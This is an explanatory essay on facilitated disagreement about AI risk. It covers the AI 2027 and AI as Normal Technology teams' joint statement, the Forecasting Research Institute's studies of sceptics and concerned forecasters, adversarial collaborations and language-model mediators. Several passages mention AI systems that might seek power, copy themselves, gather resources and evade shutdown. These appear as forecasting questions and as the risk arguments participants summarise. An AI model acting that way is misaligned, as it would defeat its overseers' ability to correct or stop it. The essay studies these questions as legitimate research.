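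Other critics thought the hours were too few. Soares's 100 hours come to two and a half working weeks, spread over years, and one reader was surprised that people had spent so little concentrated time on a disagreement about something so important. In a separate discussion, another person suggested that two experts from opposing schools should work full-time on their disagreement for six months. He wouldn't expect a week of talks to work between experts in any field, so he thought the failure of ordinary efforts was weak evidence about extraordinary ones. He thought less prominent people from each side might have to do it, because the best-known researchers' time is so valuable.

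A defender replied that Soares wasn't the only person at MIRI who had spent time on this, and that a thousand hours would be a good part of a year. Soares could use that time to look for new approaches to alignment or explain the problem to people who already think more like him. Whether six months of this would be worthwhile depends on how likely it is to work, and nobody seems to have tried it.

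People agreed more about the benefits to readers. One commenter had met several newcomers who found the 2021 conversations useful for learning why people in the field disagree. Someone at MIRI called publishing them one of the most obviously useful things the institute had done. Another observer thought such efforts had changed many readers' minds but not really those of the people arguing. This is consistent with what Soares says about bystanders. It also suggests a need for two kinds of conversation, since readers need a public record, while a researcher who might change their mind may need privacy.

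A few people proposed different goals or methods. One wanted opponents to publish a list of experiments that would help settle their dispute, let other people run them, and resume talking when the results came in. Forecasters have since tried something similar in an adversarial collaboration about AI risk. Another person thought the best chance was for one person to absorb as much as possible of both views and then match up their concepts and intuitions. He reported some success doing this with Drexler's views and MIRI's, the same two outlooks that four facilitators had worked on for three days.

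### Looking for a disagreement and not finding one

The teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* had debated each other at least three times by July 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. That month, some of them met at a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports on a July workshop about automating AI research, probably the same one. Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent the two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

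Carlini then brought Larsen and Kapoor together with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Arvind Narayanan. He drafted an essay stating what they all believed, using what they had told him at CSET and elsewhere. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied it represented their views, and Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025. The procedure resembles a very long paraphrase, in which a third person restates both sides' beliefs and both correct him. One advantage over conversation is that people can take a week to notice what is wrong with a sentence.

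The essay lists 11 points of agreement. Besides their shared view of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, the authors agree that:

- AI will be at least as important as the internet
- AI systems will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years
- even in 2029, AI systems may still fail at ordinary tasks such as booking a flight to Paris on a normal website
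- alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned
- current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons
- developers should be open about their safety measures, and independent auditors should check their systems
- governments need more technical expertise of their own
- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good
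- a rapid improvement in AI that a company kept secret would be dangerous

Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. The authors say it is "possible" that AI systems will match experts on all the listed benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and someone could agree to that whether they put the chance at 30 per cent or 90. They also all think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much further away, while Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Those dates were two to four years later than their medians when *AI 2027* came out. The team credited the change to events and improvements to their forecasting model, not to talking with their critics.

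Agreement about the near term is less surprising given how automation affects research. The authors agree that when AI automates part of the research process, the remaining parts will limit how fast research can go. If AI did 70 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the other 30, research could go at most 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3). At 99 per cent, it could go up to 100 times as fast. So people can expect similar effects for years and still disagree sharply about what happens when AI takes over the last few per cent, or whether it ever will.

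The prediction about benchmarks runs to 2027 or 2028, so it could still fail. The authors think a single system could match experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. High scores on only a few of them would not confirm the prediction.

One benchmark in the essay, SWE-bench Verified, has already lost much of its value as evidence. OpenAI audited this widely used set of programming problems and reported in February 2026 that models had seen some of them in training. At least 59 per cent of the 138 problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that high scores may not mean a job is easy to automate. The AI 2027 team also accept a gap between benchmarks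 and useful work, but think it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

Both teams made this prediction, so even if it came entirely true, it wouldn't show which team is right about the longer term. In their Asterisk essay, the authors acknowledged this difficulty and called for measurements that could distinguish between their two futures before either arrives. They said they were already working on some together. A reader asked them what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. As an example, the reader asked whether AI would still count as normal technology if, by 2027, it did 60 to 70 per cent of AI research tasks but people still had to supply the creative ideas.

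No joint set of measurements seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan have started a related project with other researchers. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for testing AI systems on real tasks as well as on benchmarks. None of the paper's 18 authors belongs to the AI 2027 team. In the project's first experiment, they had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix.

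The project's next study is closer to the main dispute. The researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished AI research, and the scientists who had worked on those questions judged and rejected the results. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the project's members recorded their predictions before the agents started. If Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland did the same for the next experiment, and their numbers differed, the result would favour one side's forecast over the other's.

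## What do measured studies show?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran the study that comes closest to measuring facilitated disagreement about AI. Over eight weeks, it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024 and in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

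### The 2022 tournament

FRI had run a larger exercise from June to October 2022, a tournament on risks to humanity. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent and of extinction at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. The two groups worked together and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither changed the other's estimates much.

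The experts and superforecasters often disagreed less about the near future. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, about five years before the experts' date and ten years before the superforecasters'. One forecast about mathematics is weak evidence about which group is right about extinction.

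Some readers thought the tournament wasn't a fair test of whether participants could come to agree. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Others complained that none of the experts could make the case for concern well. FRI designed the second study partly to test these objections.

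### Who took part

Rosenberg and colleagues chose eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent, and had stood out for explaining their forecasts well and being collaborative. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. To choose them, the team started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The team expected each member of this group to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. The sample therefore leaves out people with views in the middle.

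The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this may be the most important century in history, along with related material. Most of the discussion was in writing on an online platform. Moderators picked out the main disagreements, opened threads about them, and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two tried to summarise each other's views, then looked for cruxes together. A moderator steered most of these calls and asked follow-up questions.

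This is recognisably facilitation, but there was little of it. The team moderated about 35 one-hour calls, or just over three hours per participant (35 × 2 / 22), which is less than Tyre likes to set aside for a single disagreement. Participants spent far more time reading, writing and forecasting. The median sceptic spent 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant 31.

### Forecasts before and after

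At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The gap shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Measured as odds, the concerned median was about 330 times the sceptical one at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

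The participants' arguments may explain little of even this change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began, and someone outside the project might have made the same adjustment that spring. Another of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which could well have come from the discussions. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Their mean forecast fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, although their median rose.

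### Did the two groups understand each other?

At the end, the researchers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants gave much the same points when summarising the sceptics' case. The sceptics could also explain why alignment might be hard, why competition might make companies careless, and why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

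The researchers' comparison of the lists is better evidence of understanding than a feeling of having understood, but weaker than an Ideological Turing Test, because nobody asked the sceptics to pick out an impostor or the concerned group to predict a sceptic's answer to a new question. Some participants said that the other group had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach. They call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the main discussion and "strong" in the conclusion, but "moderate" seems more accurate.

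In Tyre's terms, the participants may have learnt to see the other view as reasonable without finding it natural. One sceptic could state the argument that AI systems will tend to seek power, but he set it aside because he had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to distrust them. Eight weeks of discussion did not change his distrust.

### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that would have an answer by 2030 and four questions for longer study. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33. They estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and what their forecast of catastrophe would be in that case. The researchers then calculated what the forecast must be if the answer was no.

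In double crux, a belief either is a crux for someone or it isn't. Rosenberg and colleagues instead measured how much the answer to a question would change a person's forecast, on average, allowing for how likely each answer was. They called this the value of information. The measure starts from the person's uncertainty about an event with probability p:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A person's uncertainty is zero when they are certain and largest when they put the probability at 50 per cent. The value of a question is their uncertainty now minus the uncertainty they can expect to have after hearing the answer.

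In the researchers' example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her forecast to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7 per cent. Her uncertainty, calculated with base-10 logarithms, is 0.217 now and would average 0.213 once she learned the answer, a reduction of about 2 per cent. A perfect crux, whose answer settled whether the catastrophe would happen, would remove all her uncertainty.

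Alice's question would have ranked among the best for the concerned group. For the typical concerned participant, the best question with an answer by 2030 removed 2.4 per cent of the uncertainty, and for the typical sceptic the best one removed 1.2 per cent. Using each person's own best question instead raised the medians to 5.3 per cent for the concerned group and 9.5 per cent for the sceptics.

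A question with a low score can still change someone's mind. For example, a concerned participant's forecast could start at 25 per cent, then fall to 6 per cent if the answer to a question was yes or rise to 30 per cent if it was no. If the chance of a yes was 20 per cent, the question would reduce their uncertainty by about 5 per cent on average. Most people would call a move from 25 to 6 per cent a change of mind, but the score is low because the answer would probably be no.

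The sceptics' forecasts also limit how much anyone can expect them to move. A person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 per cent therefore can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of rising to 1 per cent, because a tenth of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. So two people who are very far apart should rarely expect any one question to bring them together.

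### How much of the gap would close?

A second score, the value of discrimination, measured how much closer two people's views would be after they learned the answer to a question. The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the real world. It scored highest among the near-term questions for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

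The researchers worked through a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 per cent and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael would drop to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake gave the finding a 15 per cent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 per cent, which the researchers combined into 22 per cent. Weighted by that combined chance, the two possible gaps average 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5 per cent.

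In this study, most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if years pass without an alarming result, rather than from both groups moving toward the middle, as people often imagine a double crux working. Participants also disagreed about what an alarming result would mean. A few in the concerned group said they would feel somewhat safer if METR found these abilities by 2030, because it would show that the tests were working.

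### The strongest cruxes were different

The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. For comparison, the groups began with median forecasts of 25 and 0.1 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned) | Forecast if it happens (concerned) | Chance of it (sceptics) | Forecast if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
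| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
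| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Each group was most interested in whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's most informative near-term question was the one in the first row, where the five researchers included Christiano, Soares and Ngo. The typical sceptic would not have changed their view at all in response. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later. The sceptics' best question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

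Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants probably treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, and trusted some people more than others to recognise good evidence, so this need not be tribal loyalty. It still makes facilitation difficult. If Yael's crux is what Christiano thinks, and Blake doesn't consider Christiano a good judge, discussing Christiano's views further won't change Blake's mind. Yael and Blake would have to discuss why they trust different people.

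Some popular topics had little effect on forecasts. The typical person in either group would not have changed their forecast because of faster economic growth in the United States, compulsory testing of AI systems, or a split between Democrats and Republicans over AI. In some cases, this may have been because of how the question was worded. For instance, both groups thought it important whether AI systems would seek power, but a question about published demonstrations of power-seeking shifted hardly anyone's forecast, because people expected such demonstrations to be easy to produce.

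### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the team also asked about later dates and about outcomes short of an existential catastrophe, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in how people rate their own lives.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
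| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The medians in a column don't have to add up to 100. Over the whole period, the concerned group put the chance of at least one such outcome at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

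Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Several sceptics said that even a 1 per cent risk was far too high, though someone who had heard only "25 per cent" and "0.1 per cent" could easily think they considered AI harmless. A facilitator who asked about other dates and milder disasters would quickly uncover this. The totals also overstate the agreement, because two people who both say 30 per cent may disagree about whether most of that risk is extinction or misery. Nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 2450.

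### Is there one belief behind the rest?

For events before 2030, the results seem closer to Lewis's account of disagreement than to Tyre's. No question decided the matter for a typical participant, and people's views seemed to rest on many things. But Tyre claimed that some underlying belief often generates the others, and the scoring could not have detected a belief such as "long theoretical arguments are usually wrong", because it is not an event that happens by 2030.

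The discussions contain signs of such a belief. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that careful theories usually fail in practice. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several steps, and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Everyone agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

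A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described the difference as two ways of setting up the calculation. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five independent things, each with a 30 per cent chance of happening, the chance of extinction is 0.24 per cent (0.3⁵). The concerned list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are five independent things, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance of extinction is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). The arithmetic is right in both cases, and each person may find every number on the other's list plausible. A facilitator could ask them to write one list together and say what happens if each item goes the other way.

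### What the study leaves open

Because the study had no comparison group that did the same reading and forecasting without moderators, it can't show whether the moderators helped, made no difference, or kept people's views apart by encouraging them to spell out their positions. Some calls had no moderator, but they were too few and too informal to serve as a test. The study also can't show that facilitation fails, since the 22 people had only about three moderated hours each and nine of them were not specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether later attempts would do better with more time, meetings in person, and fewer people who work particularly well together. That format would be closer to Tyre's practice.

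The crux scores are also fragile, because people are not used to saying what they would believe if something happened. One question was about two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their forecast to 37 per cent. When the team asked again and gave people about an hour, the median answer was 17 per cent, below their starting forecast. The same group had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered them because of policy news.

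### Joint experiments with an arbiter

In most sciences, two people who disagree can test their views by experiment, and in an adversarial collaboration they do this together. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, they identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the dispute, gather it jointly, and publish whatever they find. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took up the method because he was tired of debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them.

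In 2001, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig published one such collaboration, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that, after reading a description of a politically active woman named Linda, many people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought that some people had misread the word "and", and that the error would go away if researchers asked how many out of 100 such women fit each description. The joint experiments showed that asking for numbers was not enough to remove the error. It did disappear when the researchers used Hertwig's clearer wording and removed the unrelated items that Kahneman's side had included in the list. The results partly supported each man, and they published different interpretations.

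*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Yet 27 of the 29 would do it again, some only with a carefully chosen partner, and most thought the work was better than their usual research.

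Bowes (2025), an adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right question in political psychology, illustrates the kind of answer these projects produce. In two studies with 6,181 participants, the collaborators tested whether people on the right are slower than others to update their beliefs on evidence, whether people at both extremes are, or whether everyone is equally slow. According to the paper's subtitle, the answer depends on the question.

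Three of the people who replied to Isch and colleagues had been arbiters, and Tyre would recognise much of what they describe. They paused meetings when tempers rose, and sometimes split the two sides into separate email threads and negotiated with each. They also chased busy people to meet deadlines. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, so that she couldn't favour anyone. Most participants reported little or no conflict, perhaps partly because of the arbiters.

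But this survey covers people who finished their collaborations. The researchers wrote to 87 scholars, and none of those who replied had abandoned one. The survey would therefore miss pairs who couldn't stand each other and any arbiter who made things worse. Also, no one compared projects with and without an arbiter.

### Two theories of consciousness

In a much larger collaboration, published in *Nature* in 2025, researchers tested two theories of consciousness against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts are connected, and in humans mainly on regions at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and independent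 laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images.

Some of each theory's predictions held and others failed. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which the researchers generally didn't find. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as someone saw the image, and the researchers didn't find that either. Both camps had to accept these failures, but neither gave up its theory.

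Even a well-run joint test may not settle a dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, points out that every theory needs a prediction for every experiment. To produce one, a theory's supporters may have to add assumptions in which they have little confidence, and which they can later drop without losing much. Looking for a test that suits everybody can also produce one that none of the theories really depends on. In double crux terms, the collaborators agree on a B that is easy to check but isn't a crux. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that one or two joint experiments will not resolve a debate that has lasted a decade, and that a longer programme needs a funder and two willing sides.

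An arbiter could help with the first problem by asking each side, before any data come in, what it would give up if its prediction failed. The FRI participants answered a similar question about events up to 2030, but they had no experiment to run, and most of the outcomes were still years away when the study ended.

### Listening and receptive language

Experiments on conversation give some support to individual skills on Tyre's list. Guy Itzchakov and colleagues published four experiments in 2024 in which people talked about a disagreement to someone who listened well, moderately or badly. Good listeners paid attention, showed that they understood, and seemed well disposed towards the speaker. People who talked to them felt more at ease and less defensive, and held less extreme attitudes afterwards. This fits Tyre's impression that people change their minds more readily when they feel someone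 has understood what they are defending.

However, a less extreme attitude isn't necessarily more accurate. If Mara is right that an experiment failed for technical reasons, a sympathetic listener who makes her less sure has not improved her judgement.

Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues studied conversational receptiveness, which means showing in words that one is willing to engage with an opposing view. Typical signs are acknowledging the other person's point and hedging one's own claims. In their 2020 paper, they reported that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively were less likely to be personally attacked by editors who disagreed with them. People who followed short instructions for writing this way also came across as more persuasive and as better partners for future work. In discussions between government officials, partners could tell who was receptive, but officials'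 ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict how receptive others found them.

That last finding is a reason to involve a third person, since someone who sounds dismissive may not know it. But both sets of experiments tested what the two people do themselves. A facilitator would have to get busy, opinionated researchers to listen or write this way for hours, and the experiments don't show that this is possible.

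### Language models as mediators

Software could act as a third party at very little cost, and researchers have started to test this. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* on the "Habermas Machine", a language model that mediates between members of a small group. Each member writes an opinion on a political question. The model drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and selects one. The members criticise that statement, and the model revises it.

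More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the project. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Views within groups also tended to move closer together. But the model's task was to write statements that a group would endorse, while Tyre wants each person to see why the other's view is plausible. Two alignment researchers could both endorse "AI systems need more testing" and understand each other no better. The human mediators also had to write statements for people they hadn't talked to, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better than a facilitator who has spent four hours in the room.

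The Double Crux Bot, announced in January 2024, was closer to Tyre's practice because its developers built it to help people in an online chat find their cruxes. It was an early attempt, and no measured results seem to have appeared.

Later work has tested language models on separate parts of the facilitator's job. In *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans* (2025), Flamino, Modi and colleagues had groups of six debate until they reached a consensus. Some groups were all human, some all models, and some half and half. The models kept to the topic better than people did and made the other players more productive, but people found them less convincing and less confident than humans. A facilitator needs to keep to the topic, but has less need to be convincing when not trying to win anyone over. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) had models argue opposite sides of disputed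 claims about COVID-19 and climate change, for judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. This resembles a trial more than a facilitated conversation, because the judge has to decide who is right.

*Who Does What*, a review of the roles that people give to language models in decisions, describes a system by Lee and colleagues for groups in which some members have little power. A member with a minority opinion tells the model privately, and the model presents it to the others as its own. This could help a junior researcher who is afraid to contradict a famous one. A human facilitator who did the same would seem to take sides and would mislead the group about who held the view. The review also cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a model played devil's advocate against the majority, with limited effect.

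These experiments mostly used members of the public, who could drop the question afterwards. The clearest exception is *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues. Its lead author, Barbara Mellers, was also the arbiter for Kahneman and Hertwig. Two camps of researchers were disputing a finding in their own field, that people shown a display of faces overestimate how many belong to a minority. They disagreed about whether the overestimate is even larger when the group is also a minority where the viewers live.

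Language models extracted and organised the competing claims, identified the central disagreements, and proposed experiments. The researchers refined the proposals and ran two experiments, which varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. People did overestimate a group more when it was also a minority in their own community. When the two sides saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

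The models did some of Tyre's work, such as distilling long arguments and keeping track of threads, and Mellers and colleagues suggest that an impartial observer like this can make the process seem fairer. But the researchers didn't compare their procedure with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so we can't tell whether the models contributed a lot or only saved some time. The two camps also had an advantage over Blake and Yael, since they could run the deciding experiment.

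## Why is the skill hard to learn and to check?

A facilitator could run difficult conversations for ten years, feel surer of herself each year, and be no better at the end. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when experience gives people skill rather than just confidence. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. Daniel Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each candidate well, but the assessments predicted almost nothing about how they later did at the training school. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about many things but mostly agreed.

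Kahneman and Klein start from Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. For instance, experienced nurses in an intensive care unit could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Kahneman and Klein conclude that to develop such skill, people need an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The nurses had both. People who pick stocks lack reliable cues, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, its price would already have risen. But people can still learn a skill when luck has a large effect on results. Poker players learn which bets are good even though they lose many of them.

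### What a facilitator finds out afterwards

Facilitation probably meets the first condition at least in part. Two people who use a word differently tend to give different examples of it, so there are cues to learn. The second condition is harder to meet.

Each case takes so much time that a facilitator might manage only one a week, or about 50 a year. Her cases would also have little in common. She might work on a dispute about AI takeoff one week and two friends' joint project the next. Most cases are confidential, so no colleague can read a transcript and point out what she missed.

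A facilitator also never sees how the conversation would have gone without her. Suppose a new technique doubled Tyre's estimated rate of dramatic successes from one in ten to one in five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance, he would need about 200 conversations with each technique, which would take about eight years at one a week.

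Asking the participants whether they were satisfied is quicker, but people who have misunderstood each other without noticing will say yes. At CFAR's workshops, participants who found a double crux rated their conversations only half a point higher, out of 10, than those who didn't, so a pair's ratings were little help in telling whether they had found one.

The quality of the feedback also depends on which judgement the facilitator is making.

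| The facilitator's judgement | What she learns, and when |
|---|---|
| Does this restatement capture Priya's point? | Priya says yes or no within a minute |
| Should I interrupt now? | Perhaps an irritated look |
| Which thread should they follow? | Nothing about the threads they dropped |
| Will Leo still think this way next year? | Nothing, unless somebody asks him next year |

Kahneman and Klein call this kind of unevenness fractionated expertise, and think most professions have it. Psychotherapists get plenty of feedback on some tasks, mostly short-term ones, but feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. The danger is that confidence in the first kind of task carries over to the second. A facilitator who is very good at restating people's arguments may be just as confident when choosing which thread to pursue, with far less reason. She can't check this by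 how sure she feels, because correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example from Robin Hogarth, who called environments where this happens "wicked". An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He was usually right because his unwashed hands spread the disease. Similarly, a facilitator who suspects that Leo is defensive might start choosing her words more carefully. Leo notices that she is handling him and gets annoyed, which she takes as confirmation that he is defensive.

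### Do therapists and mediators improve?

Like facilitators, psychotherapists spend hours listening to people and can't know how those people would have done without them, but they have many more cases, and some clinics measure the results. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), followed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at a university counselling centre, with an average of nearly five years of data per therapist. Before every session, patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life, and therapists could see the scores immediately.

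Patients improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. But the therapists' results got slightly worse with experience, by 0.012 standard deviations a year, or roughly one fewer successful patient in every 148. That decline hardly matters in practice, and the more important result is that the average therapist didn't improve despite having scores from every session. Results trended upward for 67 of the 170 therapists, but half of the 170 had 19 patients or fewer in the data, so some of those trends must be luck. Therapists did become a little better at keeping patients past the second session. FORRT's record of replications, in its entry *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, lists a 2022 replication in which Germer and colleagues largely found no link between experience and outcome.

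*Practice-Based Evidence* covers one therapist's 45 years in private practice. About 68 per cent of the patients with recorded outcomes improved, but the therapist did not become more effective over the years. Patients, and the parents of younger ones, rated the results more highly than the therapist did. Therapists are not reliable judges either. Goldberg and colleagues cite research in which therapists overestimated their own effectiveness and failed to recognise cases that were going badly.

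Even with good measurements, it takes many cases to tell a good therapist from an average one. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, the choice of therapist accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much patients improved. If ρ is that share and each therapist has n patients, the proportion of the spread in therapists' average results that reflects real differences between them is

R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

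With ρ at 0.01, each therapist needs 99 patients before R reaches one half. Facilitators may well differ more than trained therapists at one clinic do. If the choice of facilitator accounted for 10 per cent of the variation, each facilitator would need only nine conversations to reach it. Nobody knows whether 1 or 10 per cent is closer to the true figure for facilitators.

Better feedback may help. In a second study published the same year, Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and others followed therapists who had a clearer system of informative feedback, and their results suggested that therapists can improve with experience. The therapists at the university centre could use their scores however they liked, or ignore them.

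Mediators have a much clearer outcome, because they know at the end whether the parties settled. *Inside the Caucus* analyses one mediator's notes on more than 400 employment disputes, of which over 94 per cent settled. Someone with that many cases and such a definite result has a real chance to learn what produces settlements. But some of those disputes would have settled anyway, and it is hard to tell what the mediator contributed. In The Jury Expert's *Civil Case Mediations* (2009), researchers who had observed 62 civil cases compared mediation to aspirin, which works although "we don't know exactly how". They reported that in about half the cases the mediator's behaviour had no effect on the agreement, and that in the others the mediator was sometimes reacting to the parties rather than influencing them.

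A task force of the American Bar Association later reviewed the research on which of a mediator's actions help, do harm or make no difference. According to a summary from the Supreme Court of Ohio, the work, completed in 2017, led to the conclusion that the field needs more and better studies, and that until then people should be careful about calling any technique the best. Facilitators of research disagreements have far fewer cases than mediators and no equivalent of a signed settlement, so the same caution applies to Tyre's techniques.

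### Three hours for the basic pattern

CFAR's double crux class lasts 55 to 70 minutes. Tyre doubts that most participants learn the knack of finding double cruxes from it, and says in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that its most important function is to spread the concept of a crux. He thought he could teach one person the basic knack in about three hours, but was still experimenting with how. If each of the 50 or more sub-skills he has counted in the full repertoire took as long, teaching them all would need at least 150 hours of individual instruction, or nearly four working weeks, though this is a rough estimate because some skills must be much easier than others.

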